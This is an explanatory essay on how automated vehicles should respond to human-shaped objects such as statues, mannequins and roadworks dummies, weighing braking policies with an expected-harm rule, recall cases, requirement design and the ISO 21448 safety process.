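The pedestrian policy treats a human-shaped object as a person because mistaking a person for a mannequin may kill them, while braking for a mannequin jolts the car's occupants and may cause a rear-end crash. It also means engineers don't have to build a system that can tell a man in a thick coat from a shop dummy. Careful drivers likewise brake for a human shape in the lane before they know what it is. However, if a car slows for the same statue every morning, its owner may switch the system off, which would remove the protection for real pedestrians too.

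Under the obstacle policy, a car should still avoid figures, just as it should avoid bins and bollards, but it does not have to allow for the chance that they might start walking. With fewer false activations from statues, engineers could make the system more sensitive to people. However, the policy is safe only if the software almost never mistakes a person for a figure.

Under the risk policy, a car would brake hard for a shape with a 9% chance of being a person if it is in the lane, but might not react if it is behind a railing. The policy could also avoid one of the faults in Uber's software, which discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. The car could raise the probability from 40% to 60% and keep the object's history.

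Robotics offers some support for this approach. A robot that treats every place a person might go as blocked can find no safe route through a crowd, so it stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that compares several hundred possible routes and estimates the probability of a collision on each. It can reject routes above a set limit or penalize routes according to that probability. They report that this reduces freezing and improves safety, although hesitating is less of a problem for a small robot in a crowd than for a car in traffic.

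The main objection to the risk policy is that its probabilities have to be right. Of the objects given a 9% chance of being a person, about 9% should turn out to be people, and this is hard to check for something as rare as a statue. Engineers also have to put a number on the harm of hitting someone, though the same judgement is implicit in the other two policies.

### A figure in the car's path

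For an object in the car's path, the judgement fits into one line. The car should brake hard if

pH + qD > B

where p is the chance that the object is a person, H the harm of hitting a person, q the chance that it is a figure, D the damage from hitting the figure, and B the cost of hard braking. The last three quantities with a cost, H, D and B, need a common scale. The values here are invented: H is 1,000, B is 5, and D is 20 for a solid statue and 1 for a light foam figure. If the object must be either a person or a figure, q is 1 − p.

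| Object | p | pH | qD | Total | Brake hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid statue | 0.001 | 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Light foam figure | 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| Solid statue | 0.09 | 90 | 18.2 | 108.2 | Yes |
| Light foam figure | 0.09 | 90 | 0.9 | 90.9 | Yes |

The car should brake for the solid statue however small the chance that it is a person, because hitting even a statue would do more harm than braking. The three policies therefore lead to the same action for heavy objects in the lane, and can differ only for light ones when the software is very confident that the object isn't a person. With these values, the car should brake for the foam figure unless the chance that it is a person is below about 0.4%.

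This makes the obstacle policy very demanding. If people outnumber figures by 100 to 1, the software must mislabel no more than about one person in 25,000 to keep people below 1 in 250 of the objects it labels as figures. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would have to test the software on about 75,000 people without mislabelling any of them.

The rule assumes that braking prevents the collision. If braking removed only half the expected harm, the threshold for the foam figure would rise to about 0.9%. The rule also treats braking as all or nothing. Easing off gently might count as only 0.5 on the same scale, so the foam figure's total of 2 justifies it even at a probability of 0.001. Slowing down early also gives the sensors more time, and the estimate may be much better by the time the car has to decide whether to brake hard.

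Real software may contain something like D. In May 2024, a driverless Waymo car pulling over in an alley in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a collision, including that the perception system gave the pole "a low damage score". Waymo updated the software and maps of 672 vehicles. A car could also hit a bronze statue if its software correctly classified the statue as not a person but gave it a low damage score because it misclassified the bronze as cardboard.

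### What needless braking costs

Braking can lead to a rear-end crash even when it is justified. Waymo (2016) described an August 2016 crash in which one of its test cars slowed for a pedestrian entering a crosswalk, the test driver also braked, and another vehicle hit the car from behind. A following driver has even less reason to expect needless braking.

American regulators have investigated several cases of false emergency braking. CBT News reports that NHTSA escalated an inquiry it began in 2022 into about 3 million Hondas whose emergency brakes allegedly came on with nothing in the way. The agency had received 2,876 complaints, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers some 250,000 Daimler trucks and 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority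 of the false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. Hyundai has recalled 421,000 cars in the United States over unexpected braking, according to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation*.

Robotaxis have the same problem. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles to correct the software. According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the cars might brake too hard when, for example, a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk. Braking too hard for one vulnerable person can therefore endanger another riding behind.

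Hard braking can also injure people without a collision. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on workplace-safety records of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* counts more than 20 injuries, including sprains, back pain and whiplash. Many involved hard braking or sudden changes of direction. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's contractor Transdev reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after unexplained braking. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles its fleet had driven.

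About 3% of the incidents in the Honda complaints involved an injury, which allows a rough check on the invented value of B. If the same share of all needless braking caused an injury, and injuries were the only harm, a B of 5 would value the average injury at about 155, or 15% of the harm of hitting a pedestrian. That seems high for injuries that are mostly sprains and whiplash. The true share is also probably below 3%, because people are more likely to complain when someone has been hurt. On the other hand, the calculation ignores drivers who lose trust in the system and turn it off. Still, B may well be lower than 5, which would strengthen the case for braking when in doubt.

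All these figures cover needless braking for any reason, so they don't measure how often human-shaped objects cause it. The closest example is an anecdote from John McDermid, a software-safety professor at the University of York, about a driverless car that made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-size pictures of actors on the side of a bus for pedestrians. The bus was advertising a 2015 film, according to Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*. Although the headline names Waymo, McDermid gave no company or date. The pictures were also flat, so lidar could have distinguished them from people much more easily than it could a mannequin.

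### A figure beside the road

A figure beside the road will do no damage if it stays there, so the response should depend on whether it will move into the car's path. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds. In that time a person can walk about 3 metres, easily far enough to step off the pavement and into the lane, while a statue will stay where it is.

The expected harm is now p × s × H, where s is the chance that a person standing there would enter the path before the car has passed. Suppose s is 0.001 for an adult waiting calmly at the kerb. If the object is certainly a person, the expected harm is 1, which is too low to justify hard braking but enough to justify easing off, which has a penalty of 0.5. If there is only a 9% chance that the object is a person, the expected harm is 0.09 and the car can carry on. The car can tell a running child from a statue by movement alone, without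 a subtle classifier. If the child is running towards the road, s might be 0.2, so the expected harm is 200 and the car should brake hard.

Some planning software uses an object's label to decide how to predict its movement. The robot planner in *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) removes detected pedestrians from its map of fixed obstacles and predicts their movement separately. It assumes that each will continue at the same velocity, with random changes that make the predicted position less certain over time. If the detector labelled a statue as a pedestrian, the planner would start from a speed of zero but still allow for the statue moving. If the detector missed a person, the planner would leave them in the map of fixed obstacles and not allow for any movement.

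The label "inanimate" can also mislead, because an object with that label may still move. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) reports that, according to Waymo, the software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object. The robot paused at the kerb, then drove into the turning lane as the car entered the intersection. The car braked hard and hit the robot at 4 mph, but neither was damaged.

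Waymo's spokesperson added that its cars are more cautious around children and pedestrians. This account doesn't establish whether that extra caution would have prevented the collision, since the robot moved off so late. But the case exposes a weakness in any obstacle policy that assumes inanimate objects stay still, because whether an object is likely to move matters more in deciding how a car should respond than whether it is alive.

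### Six figures on the road

The policies lead to different behaviour in ordinary situations:

| Figure | Pedestrian policy | Obstacle policy | Risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue on a traffic island | Slows in case it steps off | Passes normally | Passes normally, but watches for people beside it |
| Mannequin on the pavement | Slows | Passes normally | Slows slightly if the pavement is busy |
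| Scarecrow by a rural road | Slows, perhaps sharply | Passes normally | Eases off early while unsure |
| Child-shaped bollard | Slows | Passes normally | Slows, because children may be near |
| Roadworks dummy | Slows and leaves room | Steers around it if necessary | Slows, because workers may be near |
| Walking humanoid robot | Predicts a walking path | Depends on whether obstacles may move | Predicts its path from its movement |

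A statue on a traffic island is the best case for treating a human-shaped object as an ordinary obstacle. It never moves, a map can record it, and thousands of cars pass it every day, so even a small chance that each car brakes for it adds up. But the software should lower its estimate that an object is a person only for the statue itself, never for the whole island, where real people may be standing.

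Mistaking a mannequin outside a shop for a pedestrian changes little if the pavement is crowded, because the car should already be driving cautiously around the shoppers. Feifel, Franke and colleagues similarly argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that false detections in general are much less disruptive when they coincide with groups of real pedestrians than when they occur where nobody is standing. A mannequin standing alone is therefore more of a problem. If the wind blows it into the road, the rule for objects in the path applies.

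A scarecrow is difficult for a car to handle because its flapping clothes keep it from looking motionless, and cars on rural roads are often travelling fast. At 80 km/h, full braking on a dry road takes about 28 metres after the system has reacted, and a driver close behind would have little chance to respond. However, the scarecrow is likely to be well outside the road, which the car can establish from a distance without identifying the object. Easing off early causes little delay and gives the car time to check the object's position.

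Some schools put bollards shaped like children along the kerb to make drivers slow down. A car that slows for one is doing what the school intended, even if its software misclassifies the bollard as a child. Classifying it correctly and driving past at full speed would be worse, because a school gate is one of the most likely places for a real child to run out. Even a bollard correctly classified as plastic is useful evidence that children may be nearby.

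The same is true of the dummies that some road crews set up to wave a flag or a baton at traffic. These dummies are meant to slow drivers down, and a car that treats one as a bin may not slow down. The dummy also often takes the place of a worker, with other workers close by. Its high-visibility clothes are another problem, because some of the cars that AAA and IIHS tested failed to respond to figures in reflective clothing at night. A car with that weakness might overlook both the dummy and the workers.

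A humanoid robot walks, stops and changes direction roughly as a person does, so a model of pedestrian movement will probably predict its path better than a model of fixed obstacles. If it steps into the lane, it is also heavy enough to damage the car and perhaps injure the occupants. With a D of 20, the rule would justify hard braking even if the software were certain that the robot wasn't human. A car that follows the pedestrian policy would handle the robot well without any new rule.

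Together, the cases support the risk policy for objects beside the road and something close to the pedestrian policy for objects in the lane, where hard braking is usually right anyway. The obstacle policy is defensible for mapped statues and other fixed objects that the car has plenty of time to examine, but it is a poor default for anything the car has only just detected.

### Writing the requirement

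Engineers can't build or test to the requirement "The system shall detect all pedestrians", although it is a natural first attempt. No finite test can confirm that a system detects every pedestrian. The requirement also doesn't specify what the car should do after detecting someone, and a detector could meet it while labelling every tree as a pedestrian.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets much more careful requirements for SMIRK, a pedestrian automatic emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The words "only if" forbid needless braking. The paper rates needless braking as less severe than missing a pedestrian but harder for the driver to control, since a driver can brake when the system doesn't but can't counteract emergency braking.

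Read literally, though, "only if" also means that SMIRK must not brake for a statue lying in the lane. Borg and colleagues assume that the car has other systems for other objects, which is reasonable for a demonstrator, but a manufacturer would have to make sure one of those systems covered statues. SMIRK also has a "safety cage" that rejects camera images unlike those in its training data. A mannequin looks like the people in the training data, so the cage would probably accept it, but it might reject a person in very unusual clothes.

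SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. It can meet the false-detection limit even if it mistakes a particular statue for a pedestrian every time. If 50 of 100,000 test images showed the statue, those 50 errors would be 0.05% of the total, half the permitted rate, yet the car might brake on every approach. Borg and colleagues guard against repeated misses with a separate limit on errors within short sequences of images, but they set no such limit for false detections.

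Error limits should also depend on distance. *The missing link* (2021) points out that a missed or false detection close to the car may be hazardous, while the same error far away is harmless. Feifel and colleagues calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to brake on a slippery road, including some spare distance, and separately counted misses among clearly visible pedestrians within that range. Of their four types of detector, the one with the worst average miss rate on the usual benchmark (11.6%) had the second-best rate within braking range (4.5%). The margins of error overlap, so the new ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that the usual score is a poor guide to the errors that matter most.

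A better requirement names human-shaped objects and sets a response, an error limit and test cases for each situation. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Situation | Required response | Highest acceptable error rate | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the path | Avoid the collision, or slow as much as possible | 1 in 1,000 encounters, for each group of people separately | Targets standing, walking and sitting, in ordinary, long and reflective clothes |
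| Human-shaped object in the path | The same as for a person | The same | Soft copies of a mannequin, a fallen statue and a roadworks dummy |
| Stationary human-shaped object outside the path | No braking above 0.25 g | 1 in 1,000 passes, for each object separately | Statue on an island, mannequin by a shop door, scarecrow behind a fence |
| Person close to a human-shaped object | The same as for a person alone | No more misses than without the object | Target stepping out from behind a statue |

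The second row means that the car doesn't have to distinguish people from figures in its lane, and the test target needs no special exception. The third row adds the negative tests that the official programmes lack, using the deceleration limit from the American false-activation tests. The fourth row prevents manufacturers from meeting the third by making the car ignore everything near a known statue.

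Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. No laboratory could do that many on a track for every row and every figure. A manufacturer could do most of the runs by replaying sensor recordings through the software, then repeat a random sample on the track, much as Euro NCAP checks manufacturers' predictions with a few runs.

### One statue through ISO 21448

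ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, sets out a process for finding and testing such cases. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process clause by clause. A life-size bronze statue on a traffic island at a bend in the road can serve as an example. A car approaching at 50 km/h points straight at the statue until the driver steers.

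The process starts in clause 5, with the specification. Suppose this car brakes hard whenever the camera labels an object a pedestrian and the car would reach it within 1.5 seconds on its present course. At 50 km/h, that is a distance of about 21 metres. Most drivers will have started to steer by then, but a few will start later.

Under Clause 6, engineers assess what harm the car's behaviour could do. Braking for the statue could lead to a harmful rear-end crash that the driver can't reliably prevent, so the engineers have to set a limit on the risk. In an example in the standard, the system should brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end crashes. If a country's cars drove 600 billion km a year and had 300,000 rear-end crashes, the limit would be one needless braking event per 2 million km.

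That limit is stricter than necessary, because most needless braking doesn't cause a crash. The standard allows engineers to divide the limit by the chance that braking leads to harm. If another vehicle is close behind in one of every five needless braking events, and its driver fails to stop in time in one of every ten of those, then one event in 50 causes a crash, and the car is allowed to brake needlessly once per 40,000 km.

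In clause 7, the engineers look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The statue exposes two insufficiencies: the detector can't tell bronze from a person, and the specification doesn't account for the bend in the road. The triggering condition is a human-shaped statue straight ahead combined with a driver who steers late. Until someone has shown that this combination makes the car brake, engineers can call it a "potential triggering condition", a term defined in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023).

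If the risk is too high, clause 8 requires a change to the system. The engineers could make the detector reject motionless figures, but then it might also reject people waiting at a crossing. *PCICF* (2025) recounts the standard's own example of this kind of error, in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data. It would be safer to improve the path prediction, using the map and the lane markings to work out that the car is about to follow the bend. The detector could keep labelling the statue as a pedestrian, and no real person would become harder to detect. After any change, the analysis starts again from the new specification.

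Clause 9 covers the test strategy. If the engineers relied on ordinary driving, the distance they would need without a single needless braking event is

distance = −ln(α) / R

where R is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too unsafe. With α at 5% and R at one per 40,000 km, the distance is about 120,000 km. Suppose the engineers allow statues a tenth of the total, or one event per 400,000 km. The distance needed to confirm this by ordinary driving would then be 1.2 million km, nearly all of it on roads without statues.

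A shorter method, which Betschinske and colleagues also describe, calculates the rate by multiplying how often a car meets the triggering condition by how often it then brakes. If cars meet such a statue once per 10,000 km, the car is allowed to brake on one pass in 40. By the same formula, about 120 passes without braking would be enough to show that it stays within this limit. The frequency of statues is also an estimate, and if each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is at least 90% instead of 95%.

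A car that just met the limit would still make a needless emergency stop about once a month for someone who drives past the statue twice every working day, or 40 times a month. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across statues. The detector may mistake one statue for a person every time and another never, so 120 passes of a single statue provide little evidence of how the car will respond to others. For these reasons, the sample requirement sets a separate limit for each object, at a much stricter 1 in 1,000.

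For verification under clause 10, the engineers turn the triggering condition into test scenarios. They drive towards a copy of the statue at several speeds, steering early in some runs and late in others, and the car passes if it follows the bend without braking hard. They also have a pedestrian target step off the island from behind the statue, and the car has to brake. These runs matter as much as the first set, because a car that ignored everything on the island would pass every run in the first set.

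Clause 11 covers situations nobody has thought of, which engineers look for through long drives on public roads. Engineers then assemble the evidence under clause 12 and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to keep monitoring the cars after sale. New statues and scarecrows keep appearing, and a cluster of hard braking at one bend may be the first sign that the cars have encountered a figure nobody tested.
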